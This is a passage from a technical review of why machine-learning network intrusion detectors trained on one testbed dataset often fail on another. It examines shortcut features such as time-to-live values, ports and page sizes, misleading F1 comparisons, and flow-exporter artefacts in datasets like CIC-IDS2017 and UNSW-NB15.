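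This is only an inference from the F1 scores, and it fits the other targets less well. On ToN-IoT, the three detectors beat the score for flagging every flow by more than seven points, so they must have let some benign flows pass. If they caught every attack, they flagged about 60% of the benign flows. On UNSW-NB15, they scored below that baseline, so they must have missed attacks. An F1 of 4.9% could mean either that they flagged all the benign flows and missed over a third of the attacks, or that they raised no false alarms and caught only 2.5% of the attacks.

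Layeghy and Portmann looked for an explanation using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature moved a model's output for a given flow. When the Extra Tree trained on BoT-IoT classified ToN-IoT flows, only one feature had any effect: the flow's highest time-to-live value, a number in each packet that falls by one at every router. High values moved the output towards attack and low values moved it towards benign. On UNSW-NB15, the same feature moved the output towards benign for most flows, which is evidence that the detector did not flag nearly everything there. If all three algorithms had learned the same threshold on this feature, that would explain their identical scores.

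The same analysis showed why a detector can perform worse on another dataset. When a feed-forward network trained on UNSW-NB15 classified flows from that dataset, high values of most of the important features indicated attacks and low values indicated benign traffic. On ToN-IoT, this pattern almost disappeared. Layeghy and Portmann conclude that near-perfect scores come from simple rules of this kind, and that a detector transfers only if its rule also holds in the target dataset. However, SHAP values describe which features a model used, so they can't show whether a rule reflects the attack's behaviour or an artefact of the laboratory setup.

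### Why transfer depends on direction

Layeghy and Portmann found that swapping the training and test datasets could change the result greatly. For example, their Extra Tree classifier had an F1 of 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% in the reverse direction. Cantone and colleagues describe another study, by Sarhan and colleagues, that obtained averages of 87.9% and 9.4% for the same two directions.

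Much of this asymmetry could come from F1 itself, since a detector that flagged every flow would show a larger F1 difference between these two targets than either study found. Without recall and false positive rates, nobody can tell how much of the published difference reflects what the detectors learned.

Comparing several training networks on one target avoids this problem, because the attack share stays the same. On BoT-IoT, the Extra Tree scored 94.8% after training on UNSW-NB15 and 24.4% after training on ToN-IoT. The random forest, a closely related method, showed the opposite order (7.6% and 46.8%), so the result depended on details of the algorithm as well as on the two networks. These scores could also vary between training runs, since Zaro's results on unseen port scans varied widely even when only the random choices in training changed. Layeghy and Portmann give a single figure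 for each combination, which doesn't show how large that variation is.

Cantone and colleagues provide better evidence of a real asymmetry, since their datasets have similar proportions of attacks. Detectors transferred better from the 2018 data to the 2017 data than the reverse, whichever exporter produced the flows. Cantone and colleagues suggest that the 2018 data cover more kinds of traffic because they contain over seven times as many flows. But the number of flows alone doesn't explain why FTP-Patator transferred in the opposite direction.

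Variety in the training flows is a better explanation for that attack. In the LycoS versions, its 4,003 flows from 2017 have 3,988 different packet rates, while its 190,300 flows from 2018 have 54. A detector trained on the 2017 flows has to learn a broad region of feature space, which may include the narrow region that the 2018 flows occupy. A detector trained on the 2018 flows can learn a tight boundary around that narrow region and miss almost everything outside it. Cantone and colleagues propose this explanation for the one-way results in general.

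However, it makes the wrong prediction for LOIC. Detectors trained on the 2018 flows worked on the 2017 flows, even though average packet length is constant in the 2018 flows and varies in the 2017 flows. The features that Cantone and colleagues selected as most informative suggest a reason. For the 2017 data, they included average packet length, which changed between the networks. For the 2018 data, they included the number of FIN flags, which mark the end of a connection. This number took one value in the 2018 attack flows and only two in the 2017 flows. The detectors trained on the 2018 data may have relied on a feature that happened to stay useful, but this is a guess, because they had access to all the features.

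The bound by Ben-David and colleagues is nearly the same whichever network is used for training, so it does not help predict which direction will work better. The divergence *d* and the smallest combined error λ are the same in both directions. Only the source error differs, and it is close to zero for most of these detectors.

### Do anomaly detectors transfer better?

An anomaly detector cannot learn how one laboratory configured its attacks, which removes one cause of failure, but it may flag ordinary activity on the target network as anomalous.

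Layeghy and Portmann conclude that anomaly detectors transfer better than supervised models. The F1 scores of their three anomaly detectors fell by 28 points on average, half the drop of the supervised models. But they tested the anomaly detectors on data with equal numbers of attack and benign flows, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7%. The one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign training flows, averaged 67.3% when trained and tested on the same dataset and 49.4% when tested on a different one. Its score fell less than those of the supervised models partly because it started barely above what flagging everything achieves. The isolation forest, which scores a flow by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, started higher and lost 50 points. Seven of the 36 transfer results for the three anomaly detectors beat flagging everything.

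Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues report more measures in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*. They trained four anomaly detectors on 50,000 benign flows from CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested each on both networks. Two of the detectors used the methods above, and the other two used principal component analysis (PCA) and a type of neural network called an autoencoder. Both PCA and the autoencoder compress a flow into fewer numbers, reconstruct it, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack.

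| Detector | AUROC within 2017 | AUROC within 2018 | AUROC 2017 → 2018 | AUROC 2018 → 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.937 | 0.849 | 0.666 | 0.634 |
| Isolation forest | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.643 | 0.588 |
| Autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0.643 | 0.575 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.641 | 0.774 |

The study is often quoted for average drops of 25.63% in accuracy and 30.45% in AUROC. Both are relative to the original score, not percentage points. The published accuracies match the 25.63% figure, a drop of 23 points from 90% to 67%. The published AUROC values give a relative drop of about 30.7%, or 29 points, which is slightly more than the text states.

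Even 67% accuracy overstates how well the detectors worked. About 73% of the flows in both test sets are attacks, so flagging every flow would give an accuracy of about 73%, and only three of the eight transfers beat that. One of the three is the support vector machine trained on the 2018 data, which had a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 73.6% on the 2017 data. These figures imply that it flagged 99.6% of the benign flows. Yet its AUROC of 0.774 was the highest of any transfer, so it could still rank attacks above much of the benign traffic, but its threshold no longer separated the two.

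Verkerken and colleagues assumed that benign flows have the same distribution in both datasets, because the same software generated them. This failure also casts doubt on that assumption. If it were true, the detector's false positive rate should have stayed about the same. But its precision and recall imply a rate of about 20% on the 2018 data, and the rate on the 2017 data was five times as high. Evidently the same traffic generator, run on a different network, can produce flows that an anomaly detector flags as anomalous.

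Cantone and colleagues tested supervised detectors on the same pair of networks, which allows a rough comparison with the anomaly detectors. On the two original datasets, supervised AUROC fell from an average of 0.98 to 0.73, while the anomaly detectors' AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.65. Supervised AUROC fell slightly less, but the studies cleaned the data differently and had different mixtures of attacks, so the small difference means little. Still, these results give no sign that anomaly detectors transfer better.

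Cantone and colleagues report that Sičić and colleagues (2023) tested autoencoders and PCA on four datasets with a common set of features. When the detectors were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, average AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.611 for the autoencoders and from 0.958 to 0.516 for PCA. Some transfers were worse than guessing, which means the detector tended to score the target's benign traffic as more anomalous than the attacks.

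### Changing the attacks but not the benign traffic

The studies described so far changed the benign traffic and the attacks together. In their cross-evaluation study, Apruzzese and colleagues kept the benign traffic fixed and added attacks from other networks. Their framework, XeNIDS, converts flows from several datasets to a common format, separates the benign flows from the attacks, and recombines them. They tested it on six datasets. The same exporter produced the flows in four of these, which reduces the chance that differences in measurement affect the result.

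For each network, they trained one random forest per attack type, using 12 features. They then tested each network's group of detectors on that network's benign traffic together with attacks from all four networks. The table gives F1 in percent, first for the network's own attacks and then for all attacks. A dash means the network's data contain no attacks of that type.

| Network | Botnet: own → all | Denial of service: own → all | Other: own → all |
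|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | – → 47.8 | 99.9 → 69.0 | 92.0 → 76.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 91.4 → 52.3 | 95.8 → 64.1 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.9 → 68.2 | 99.1 → 81.0 | 99.2 → 63.3 |
| ToN-IoT | – → 82.1 | 99.9 → 89.3 | 99.7 → 85.1 |

These scores are much higher than most of Layeghy and Portmann's. The detectors trained on ToN-IoT reached 82% on botnet attacks even though their training data contained no botnet flows. The benign test traffic came from the training network, so the false positive rate stayed at its original level, below 0.1% on every network except BoT-IoT. The test therefore left out the false alarms on a new network's benign traffic, which can make a transferred detector useless.

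The scores are optimistic for two reasons. The "all" figures include the network's own attacks, which the detectors had trained on. For each unknown attack, the researchers used labelled samples of that attack to pick the detector that caught it best, then reported that detector's score. A security team facing a new attack would not have those samples.

In another test, Apruzzese and colleagues trained detectors on one network's benign traffic and on attacks from the other networks, then tested them on held-out flows of the same foreign attacks. All the F1 scores were at least 98.6%. However, any difference between the networks would also separate benign traffic from attacks, so a detector could succeed by recognising where a flow came from. The scores therefore don't prove that attacks from elsewhere can replace local ones.

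The researchers were aware of the danger. They combined flows from a botnet called Rbot with benign traffic from four networks and compared which features mattered to the resulting detectors. These features mostly differed, so the researchers could not rule out that differences between the networks had influenced the detectors. They recommended that network owners test a detector by infecting some of their own machines.

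### Results from 2025 and 2026

A detector can also fail when the network stays the same and the attacker switches tools. *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps of Intrusion Detection Systems Across DoS Attack Variants* (2025) describes two detectors trained on 100,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017, half benign and half from Hulk, a tool that floods a web server with requests. The test sets were half benign flows and half flows from other denial-of-service tools, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

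| Tool in the test data | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Slowloris | 60.3% | 49.7% |
| Slowhttptest | 61.2% | 50.3% |

Even these scores are inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each test set. Slowloris and Slowhttptest send requests slowly, while Hulk sends them in bursts, so the detectors were unlikely to recognise them. When the training and test datasets use different denial-of-service tools, scores can therefore drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the network.

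In May 2026, Hossain, Khan and colleagues trained three supervised detectors on either UNSW-NB15 or ToN-IoT and tested them on the other, in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*. A random forest reached 95.1% and 99.8% accuracy when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 38.1% on ToN-IoT and 39.5% on UNSW-NB15 when trained on the other. However, the same-dataset tests used all the features, while the cross-dataset tests used only the seven that the datasets share: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets in each direction. Without a same-dataset test on those seven features, nobody can tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from removing the others.

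Logistic regression, which scores each flow with a weighted sum of its features, did no better than a detector that always raises an alarm when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT. Its accuracy of 77.8% and F1 of 87.5% look much better than the other transfer results, but its precision and recall imply that about 78% of the test flows were attacks and that it flagged nearly all the benign flows too. The paper's abstract omits this result when it gives transfer accuracy as below 40%.

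The random forest's scores imply that it flagged a larger share of the benign flows than of the attacks: 62% against 38% on ToN-IoT, and 84% against 53% on UNSW-NB15. Reversing all its answers would have improved its accuracy to about 60% on both datasets. So it had learned a pattern that also exists in the other dataset but is linked there to the opposite class. Real differences in traffic could cause this, and so could the way the data was prepared. Hossain and colleagues replaced protocol names with numbers, and if they did this separately for each dataset, the same number could stand for different protocols.

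In November 2026, Campos trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017, tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and got an F1 of 0.776. Cantone and colleagues had reported 0.258 for the same algorithm and datasets. Part of the difference comes from the attack share, which was 58% in Campos's test data and 17% in theirs. With 17% attacks, Campos's recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.62. The remaining difference of more than 0.3 must come from other choices that papers treat as technical details, perhaps the shallower trees and the balanced training data.

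Recent work has also extended the finding to industrial networks, where *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites losses of up to 30 points of macro-F1 between datasets. *A transfer-aware, deployment-oriented evaluation framework for NetFlow-based intrusion detection systems (TAN-IDS)* argues that performance in other environments should be a basic requirement of every evaluation. By 2026, few researchers in the field would be surprised when a detector fails to transfer, but they know much less about why it fails.

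### From testbeds to real networks

The main experiments differ in what they keep the same between training and testing.

| Study | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cantone and colleagues | Exporter, benign-traffic generator, names of most attacks; attack share is similar | Network, attack settings |
| Layeghy and Portmann | Exporter and 43 features | Network, attack types, attack share (4% to 99.6%) |
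| Verkerken and colleagues | Exporter, benign-traffic generator, attack share | Network, mixture of attacks |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Benign traffic | Attacks and the networks they came from |
| Hossain and colleagues | Seven features | Network, attacks, attack share |
| *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps…* | Network, exporter, attack share | Denial-of-service tool |

None of these experiments changes only the network. The ConCap experiment, which ran identical attacks on physical computers and on a cluster, comes closest.

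The public datasets also come from very few research groups. One group created UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity produced CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Testing a detector across all five therefore covers the practices of only two groups. A good result might come from something the training and test datasets share, such as the same traffic generator.

Testbeds may make transfer look harder than it is when they run each attack only once, with one configuration, because the detector then has little chance to learn what different versions of the attack have in common. A company that collected hundreds of real password-guessing campaigns would have much more varied training data, even from a single network. A detector trained on that data might recognise a new campaign on another network, as the detectors trained on varied FTP-Patator flows did.

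In another respect, testbeds probably make transfer look easier, because their benign traffic varies so little. A detector moved to a real network would probably encounter more unfamiliar benign traffic than one moved to another testbed. Because these biases work in opposite directions, a 56-point drop between testbeds can't be used to estimate the drop between two companies.

The failures are also only weak evidence that each network needs its own detector, because almost all the failed detectors were trained on a single source, often on highly repetitive attack flows.

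## Features that recognise the test network instead of the attack

A detector trained on traffic from a single laboratory can score almost perfectly without learning much about attacks. If every attack in the recording comes from one machine, the detector can pick out the attacks by the sender's address alone. Most researchers delete addresses for this reason, but other features can also reveal the laboratory in ways that are harder to notice.

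### How a useful feature becomes harmful

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the attack's behaviour, so its relation to the label can change when the data come from a different source. One measure of that relation is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, *P*(*z* | attack) / *P*(*z* | benign), where *z* is a value of the feature. That value is evidence of an attack if the ratio is above 1 and of benign traffic if it is below 1.

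Suppose a detector flags every flow to a certain category of port. On the source network, 90% of attack flows and 2% of benign flows use those ports. On the target network, the figures are 1% and 40%.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows in the category (recall) | 90% | 1% |
| Benign flows in the category (false positive rate) | 2% | 40% |
| Ratio | 45 | 0.025 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 30.5% |

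Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so this detector is worse than chance on the target. Reversing all its predictions would raise the figure to 69.5%, but the operator would need labelled flows from the target to know that.

Training can favour such a rule even when a better one exists. For example, a second rule might look for unanswered connections and, on both networks, catch 85% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. With equal numbers of attack and benign flows, its error rate would be 8%, against 6% for the port rule on the source. Training that selected only one rule, using the source data, would therefore select the port rule. On the target, the port rule's error rate is 69.5%, while the second rule's would still be 8%.

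### Ports, web pages and operating systems

Destination ports are a disputed case. An attacker guessing SSH passwords has to contact the port where SSH listens, so the port carries some real information about the attack. But how strongly the port indicates an attack also depends on how many benign flows go to it, and in a testbed that depends on which services the scripted users visit.

In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (2022), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues trained random forests on only the destination port, or on the service name where a dataset had no port. They used equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The port alone gave 91.8% on CIC-IDS2017, 89.7% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 75.7% on the full version of UNSW-NB15. Accuracy was highest when attacks went to ports that the simulated users rarely visited, as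 with port scans in CIC-IDS2017 (98.4%). It was lowest when attackers and users contacted the same web servers, as in one DDoS attack from an older dataset (57.9%).

D'hooge and colleagues recommend removing ports altogether, because a port is useless as a feature if the dataset has balanced attack and benign traffic on every port, and a shortcut otherwise. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, are less strict. They would exclude addresses, source ports and timestamps, but consider the destination port open to debate.

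Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis, looked for shortcuts and other flaws in seven public datasets with more than 65 classes of attack. He describes six kinds of flaw:

- attack flows with too little variety
- features that predict the label without any connection to how the attack works
- classes with no clear rule for what belongs in them
- wrong labels
- configuration mistakes that make an attack fail in the same way every time
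- network faults that make identical attacks look different

To find suspicious features, Flood trained a random forest on one feature at a time and recorded the best F1 score for each attack class. A single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.99 for 10 of the 14 classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. (Cantone and colleagues also got good within-dataset scores from one feature.) For the flooding tool Hulk, the feature was the amount of data a machine offers to accept when a connection opens, which depends largely on the machine's operating system. The same feature identified none of the Hulk attacks in CIC-IDS2017.

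The laboratory's choice of target can also give attack traffic a feature specific to the test network. In CIC-IDS2017, all the denial-of-service attacks requested the Apache server's default web page. In about 97% of these flows, the server's replies totalled within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that Flood did not find in the benign traffic. A detector that learned this number would miss the same attack on any other page. Flood also compared LUCID, a neural network that reads 100 values per flow, with a random forest that used only two size totals and the duration. Both had an F1 of 0.997 on these attacks.

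In UNSW-NB15, protocol and time-to-live values separate attacks from benign flows with 98% accuracy. A packet's initial time-to-live value depends on the sender's operating system, and in this dataset the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems than the machines that received benign traffic. Time-to-live was also the only feature that influenced one of Layeghy and Portmann's transferred detectors.

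A high score from one feature is only a warning sign, because one feature is enough to detect some attacks. A flood of identical packets, for example, is easy to detect on any network where no other traffic looks like it. The Hulk result is stronger evidence because the feature stopped working when the same tool appeared in another dataset.

### One packet at a time

Some detectors classify single packets instead of flows, which leaves them little to learn except shortcuts. In a SYN flood, an attacker sends a server many requests to open connections but never completes them. Each request looks like the start of an ordinary connection, and only the absence of later packets reveals the attack. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, use this example to argue that high scores from single packets probably come from addresses, ports and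 other identifiers. They reviewed 68 studies from 2019 to 2023 and found that ten used individual packet features.

They also showed that even packet size can act as an identifier. Their data contained four recordings of an attack that floods a device with UDP packets, and within each recording the attack packets had a constant size. A decision tree that used only packet size had 100% accuracy in cross-validation on the second recording, and also when tested on the fourth, where the attack packets had the same size. On the third recording, where the size was different, its accuracy was 3.2%. Judging by the other published scores, it gave every packet in that recording the same label, presumably benign.

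All four recordings belong to the same dataset, so the attacker could make the detector fail just by changing the packet size, without the detector being moved to a new network.

### Small detectors on industrial networks

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, July 2026) tests a decision tree, a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, each under 8 kilobytes and small enough to run on cheap industrial hardware. Hakim and colleagues trained these detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 kinds of attack, then tested them on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

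The three datasets share no raw features, so the researchers built 16 yes-or-no features that all three could share. Four are TCP control flags, and four give the protocol. The other eight put the source and destination ports each into one of four categories: no port, well-known (below 1024), registered (1024 to 49151) or dynamic (49152 and above). The researchers used broad categories to try to stop the detectors from memorising port numbers.

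The researchers tested each detector on two samples from each target, one they call balanced and one with the dataset's natural share of attacks. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham, "balanced" | Gotham, natural | WUSTL, "balanced" | WUSTL, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.530 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward | 0.972 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.104 |
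| Convolutional | 0.971 | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.424 | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.391 | 0.093 |

Every detector appears to do better on WUSTL than on Gotham on the "balanced" samples, but the order reverses on the natural samples. Hakim and colleagues conclude that the choice of sample can determine which network looks harder.

The reversal occurred because the share of attacks changed greatly between the two WUSTL samples and hardly at all between the two Gotham samples. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL sample and about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample, so neither was balanced. In the natural samples, the shares were 7.3% and 10.6%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.54 on the "balanced" WUSTL sample and 0.14 on the natural one, almost exactly the decision tree's scores.

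Recall and the false positive rate avoid this problem. The next table shows the recall on the natural samples and the false positive rates that the published scores imply.

| Detector | Gotham recall | Gotham false positives | WUSTL recall | WUSTL false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 57% | 98% | 99% |
| Feed-forward | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Convolutional | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
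| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

On WUSTL, all four detectors flagged nearly every benign flow and a smaller share of the attacks, so they did worse than chance. On Gotham, the tree did no better than chance, but the feed-forward network and the LSTM could still distinguish attacks from benign traffic to some extent.

To find out what the detectors had learned, Hakim and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the tree and the feed-forward network. In both, the five most important features were port categories, which accounted for 83% of total importance in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port. Records with no destination port make up 40.5% of the attacks in the source dataset, Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% and 0.09% of those in the two targets, Gotham and WUSTL.

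The broad categories therefore still allow a shortcut, because a detector that cannot memorise port 80 can learn that attacks in this dataset often have no destination port. With exact port numbers, the tree and the LSTM scored higher on the source than the other two detectors, but this advantage disappeared with the categories. Hakim and colleagues give no transfer scores for exact ports or for a version without port features, so it is unclear whether the categories helped on the targets.

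The figures of 96 and 435 also don't explain the whole failure. They compare only attacks, but the effect of a shortcut also depends on how common the category is in benign traffic, which the paper doesn't report. A category's rarity among the target's attacks can explain why the tree missed some of them, but not why all four detectors raised alarms on almost every benign flow in WUSTL.

WUSTL does not record TCP flags, so the researchers set all four to zero, which might lead a detector to recognise the network instead of the attack. Real TCP packets nearly always carry at least one of these flags, and attackers sometimes send packets without any to probe for open ports. Ordinary WUSTL traffic could therefore look unusual, or even like an attack, to a detector trained on real flags. Hakim and colleagues propose removing the flags from all three datasets to test how much they matter. WUSTL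 records also describe flows, while records in the other two datasets describe single packets.

The port category may partly be an error in the source data. ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, has no ports, but it makes up only 11.5% of the training records, and TCP makes up nearly all the rest. The published scores imply that about half of the records are attacks. If 40.5% of those attacks have no destination port, they are about 20% of all records, far more than ICMP can account for. The remainder would have to be TCP packets, but every TCP packet has a destination port. Missing values in the dataset's files would explain the discrepancy, assuming that all these figures describe the same sample.

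Some detectors recovered when Hakim and colleagues gave them labelled data from Gotham. The LSTM's F1 rose to 0.585 with 2,961 labelled records, but reached only 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 records, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network improved only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network did not improve at all.

These results do not show that trees adapt better than neural networks. The researchers retrained the tree on the original data and the new records together, but trained the networks further on the new records alone. The difference between the LSTM and the convolutional network is more informative because both were trained the same way.

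In a separate test on 100 source records, the researchers altered feature values to fool the detectors. Accuracy fell by about 45 percentage points for the tree and the convolutional network, and by 88 for the other two. Those two transferred best to Gotham, so resistance to manipulation did not predict better transfer.

### Finding shortcuts by attribution

Methods like SHAP, which attribute a detector's output to its features, can reveal problems that don't show up in the test score. Using feature importance, Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 recognised botnet traffic by its RST packets, which abort or refuse a connection. Two thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach their controller had failed, so the forest had learned to recognise failed connections.

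Engelen and colleagues then corrected the dataset and retrained the forest. To detect the slow-request attack Slowhttptest, the forest now relied on the gaps between packets, as a human analyst would. Its F1 score for this attack hardly changed, from 0.98 to 0.99, so only attribution revealed that the retrained forest was using better evidence.

But someone still has to judge whether a feature makes sense. RST packets look suspicious as a feature only to a reader who knows what they do and how often the botnet's connections failed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that, in machine learning generally, explanations may not expose a misleading signal that the user doesn't already suspect.

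SHAP values also depend on the records used to calculate them. Hakim and colleagues used 200 records from the source network, where the TCP flags seemed to matter little. The flags could still have a large effect on WUSTL, where they are all zero. Running the same analysis on WUSTL records would show whether the flags caused the false alarms.

As a complementary check, Flood suggests altering a feature in a way that leaves the attack intact. In ISCX 2012, an older testbed dataset, a random forest detected one web attack almost perfectly, mainly from the number of bytes sent in each direction. Small changes to those two numbers quickly lowered its F1 score. An attacker can easily send a few more bytes, so a detector that depends on exact byte counts has probably learned a shortcut.

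### Finding shortcuts by ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove a feature, retrain the detector and compare the scores. This measures how well a detector can do without the feature, not how much the original detector used it. Excluding one category of attack, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in the dataset that Roy and Minu studied. Yet removing the addresses lowered the macro-F1 of a boosted-decision-tree detector only from 88.4% to 88.1%. The original detector may not have used the addresses, or it may have used them and the retrained detector used other features in their place.

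When Roy and Minu also removed ports and application data, the score rose to 92.6%. All four of their detectors improved, which suggests those features had been making detection worse. But the gains were small compared with the variation between their three splits of the data.

Ablation can also make a shortcut look valuable if the test data contain the same shortcut. Roy and Minu added timestamps to the behaviour features, and the boosted trees reached 99.3%, even on whole recordings that were absent from training. The laboratory had recorded each type of attack in its own period, so training and test recordings of the same attack had similar dates, which no future attack will share.

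Removing features can also remove real evidence of an attack. In DNS beaconing, an infected machine contacts its controller through requests that look like ordinary lookups of website names. Recall on this attack fell from 27.8% to zero when the detectors had only behaviour features. The ablation doesn't show whether the lost detections depended on a real sign of beaconing or on another quirk of the laboratory.

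Label errors can also change the result. Flood removed timestamps from the input to CADE, a system that looks for attacks unlike those in its training data. On the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018, CADE's F1 for infiltration attacks fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.05. On a corrected version, it was 0.99 with timestamps and 1.00 without them. For password guessing over SSH, however, removing timestamps reduced the score to zero even on the corrected data. The timestamp could serve as a shortcut, but how much CADE relied on it depended on the attack and the labels.

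A better test uses data in which the suspected shortcut no longer works. *IoTGeM* (Kostas, Just and Lones, 2024) tests each feature by itself within one recording, on a second recording and on a different dataset. It keeps a feature only if the feature beats chance on the different dataset and in at least one of the other two tests. This would remove many identifiers, but a shortcut could still pass if that dataset shared it, and a feature that helps only in combination with others could fail.

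Researchers can also deliberately break the link between the attack and the details of the test network. Flood generated new denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of web page size and attacker bandwidth. A detector that had memorised the 11,595-byte page would fail on most of this traffic, while one that recognised the attack's behaviour should still work.

### Do shortcuts support the uniqueness argument?

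A shortcut failure shows only that one detector relied on the wrong feature. It is poor evidence for the strong reading of the uniqueness argument, that no shared detector can work. In the two-rule example, the port rule fails on the target network, but the rule about unanswered connections has an 8% error on both networks, so the smallest combined error, λ, is at most 0.16.

Real detectors also seem able to learn better rules than they do by default. Flood trained a neural network to satisfy formal constraints on its output, which he wrote using knowledge of network traffic. He reports that this improved accuracy on other datasets by more than 35%. If conflicts between the computer networks had caused the whole failure, changing how the detector learned from its source data could not have helped so much.

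Still, some features that look like shortcuts reflect real differences between networks. If nobody at a law firm uses FTP, an old protocol for transferring files, a detector trained there could reasonably treat any FTP connection as suspicious. At a printing company whose customers send files by FTP, the same rule would constantly raise false alarms. This failure fits the uniqueness argument, but a shared detector might avoid it if each site supplied a list of the services it uses, much like the list of authorised scanners.

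Researchers could distinguish a real difference between networks from a badly built dataset by launching new attacks on the source network with other tools, targets and settings. If the detector fails there too, the move to another network was not the main problem. If it still works on the source network but fails on the target network, the networks probably differ in a way that affects detection. Someone other than the dataset's creators should run these attacks, because attacks from one laboratory can share a quirk, as Campos suspects the cross-site scripting attacks do.

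The packet-size rule has already failed such a test, because it stopped working on another recording from the same dataset. A rule based on the size of Apache's default page would fail as soon as an attacker requested a different page. A rule about FTP could keep passing for years at the law firm. The question remains open for the port categories in the industrial study until someone repeats the test with the same kind of record and real TCP flags in all three datasets.

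## Different measuring tools, labels and data sources

Two research teams can record the same network and produce different datasets. To turn packets into labelled flows, they have to decide where to record, which packets to keep, when a flow ends, which machine counts as the sender, how to calculate each feature and what to call an attack. If the teams make any of these choices differently, a detector trained on one dataset will encounter a distribution shift on the other, even though the network is the same.

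### From the cable to the label

The capture point determines which traffic the recording contains. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, a testbed dataset, has separate recordings from outside and inside one network. If a firewall blocks a scan, the scan appears only in the outside recording. Devices at the boundary can also rewrite addresses. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) point out in *Network Intrusion Detection* that every flow labelled as a port scan in CIC-IDS2017 carries the firewall's address.

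On a busy network, the exporter may keep only a sample of the packets. If it keeps each packet with a probability of 1 in 100, a scan that sends one packet to each of 1,000 ports would leave about ten flows. Loading a web page with 14 packets out and 40 back would leave no flow 58% of the time. Otherwise it would usually leave a flow of one or two packets, which looks much like a scan.

The exporter also needs a rule for ending a flow, because some connections stay open for hours. CICFlowMeter cut flows after 120 seconds in CIC-IDS2017. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues, 2024) used a 60-second limit when processing the same packets with another tool. The table shows how such limits affect a ten-minute remote login that exchanges ten packets per second.

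| Time limit | Flows | Duration of each | Packets in each | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 600 s | 6,000 | 10 |
| 120 s | 5 | 120 s | 1,200 | 10 |
| 60 s | 10 | 60 s | 600 | 10 |

The limit changes the totals but not the rate. A detector that learned to flag connections longer than five minutes would never raise an alarm on data with a 120-second limit.

The limit can also change the share of flows that are attacks. Suppose a network has 900 benign connections of a few seconds each and 100 attack connections of ten minutes each, as in a slow-request attack. Attacks make up 10% of the flows without a limit, 36% with the 120-second limit and 53% with the 60-second limit. An analyst with only the flow records might mistake this change for a prior shift between two networks.

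TCP connections normally end when each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN and recorded the few packets that followed as extra flows. Engelen and colleagues calculated that these extra flows make up 25.9% of CIC-IDS2017. They contain nothing of the attack itself, but their details vary with the attack tool, and a random forest learned to distinguish the extra flows of different attacks.

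Features such as bytes sent and bytes received depend on a flow's direction. CICFlowMeter treats the sender of the flow's first packet as the source. Engelen and colleagues found that when a leftover flow timed out, the next flow could start in the wrong direction, which swapped the sent and received features. The labelling rule also used the direction, so it labelled some attack flows "benign".

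Even when two tools group packets into the same flows, they may calculate the features differently. Rosay and colleagues found 34 miscalculated features in the published files of CIC-IDS2017, and 23 in a version of CICFlowMeter from 2021. The 2021 version used whole-number division for some ratios, so 40 packets one way and 14 the other would give 2 instead of 2.86. It counted the first packet of every flow twice in some packet-length statistics. It also swapped the counts of FIN and URG flags (URG marks urgent data). A detector trained on that version's "FIN count" and then moved to a correct exporter would receive a different quantity under the same name.

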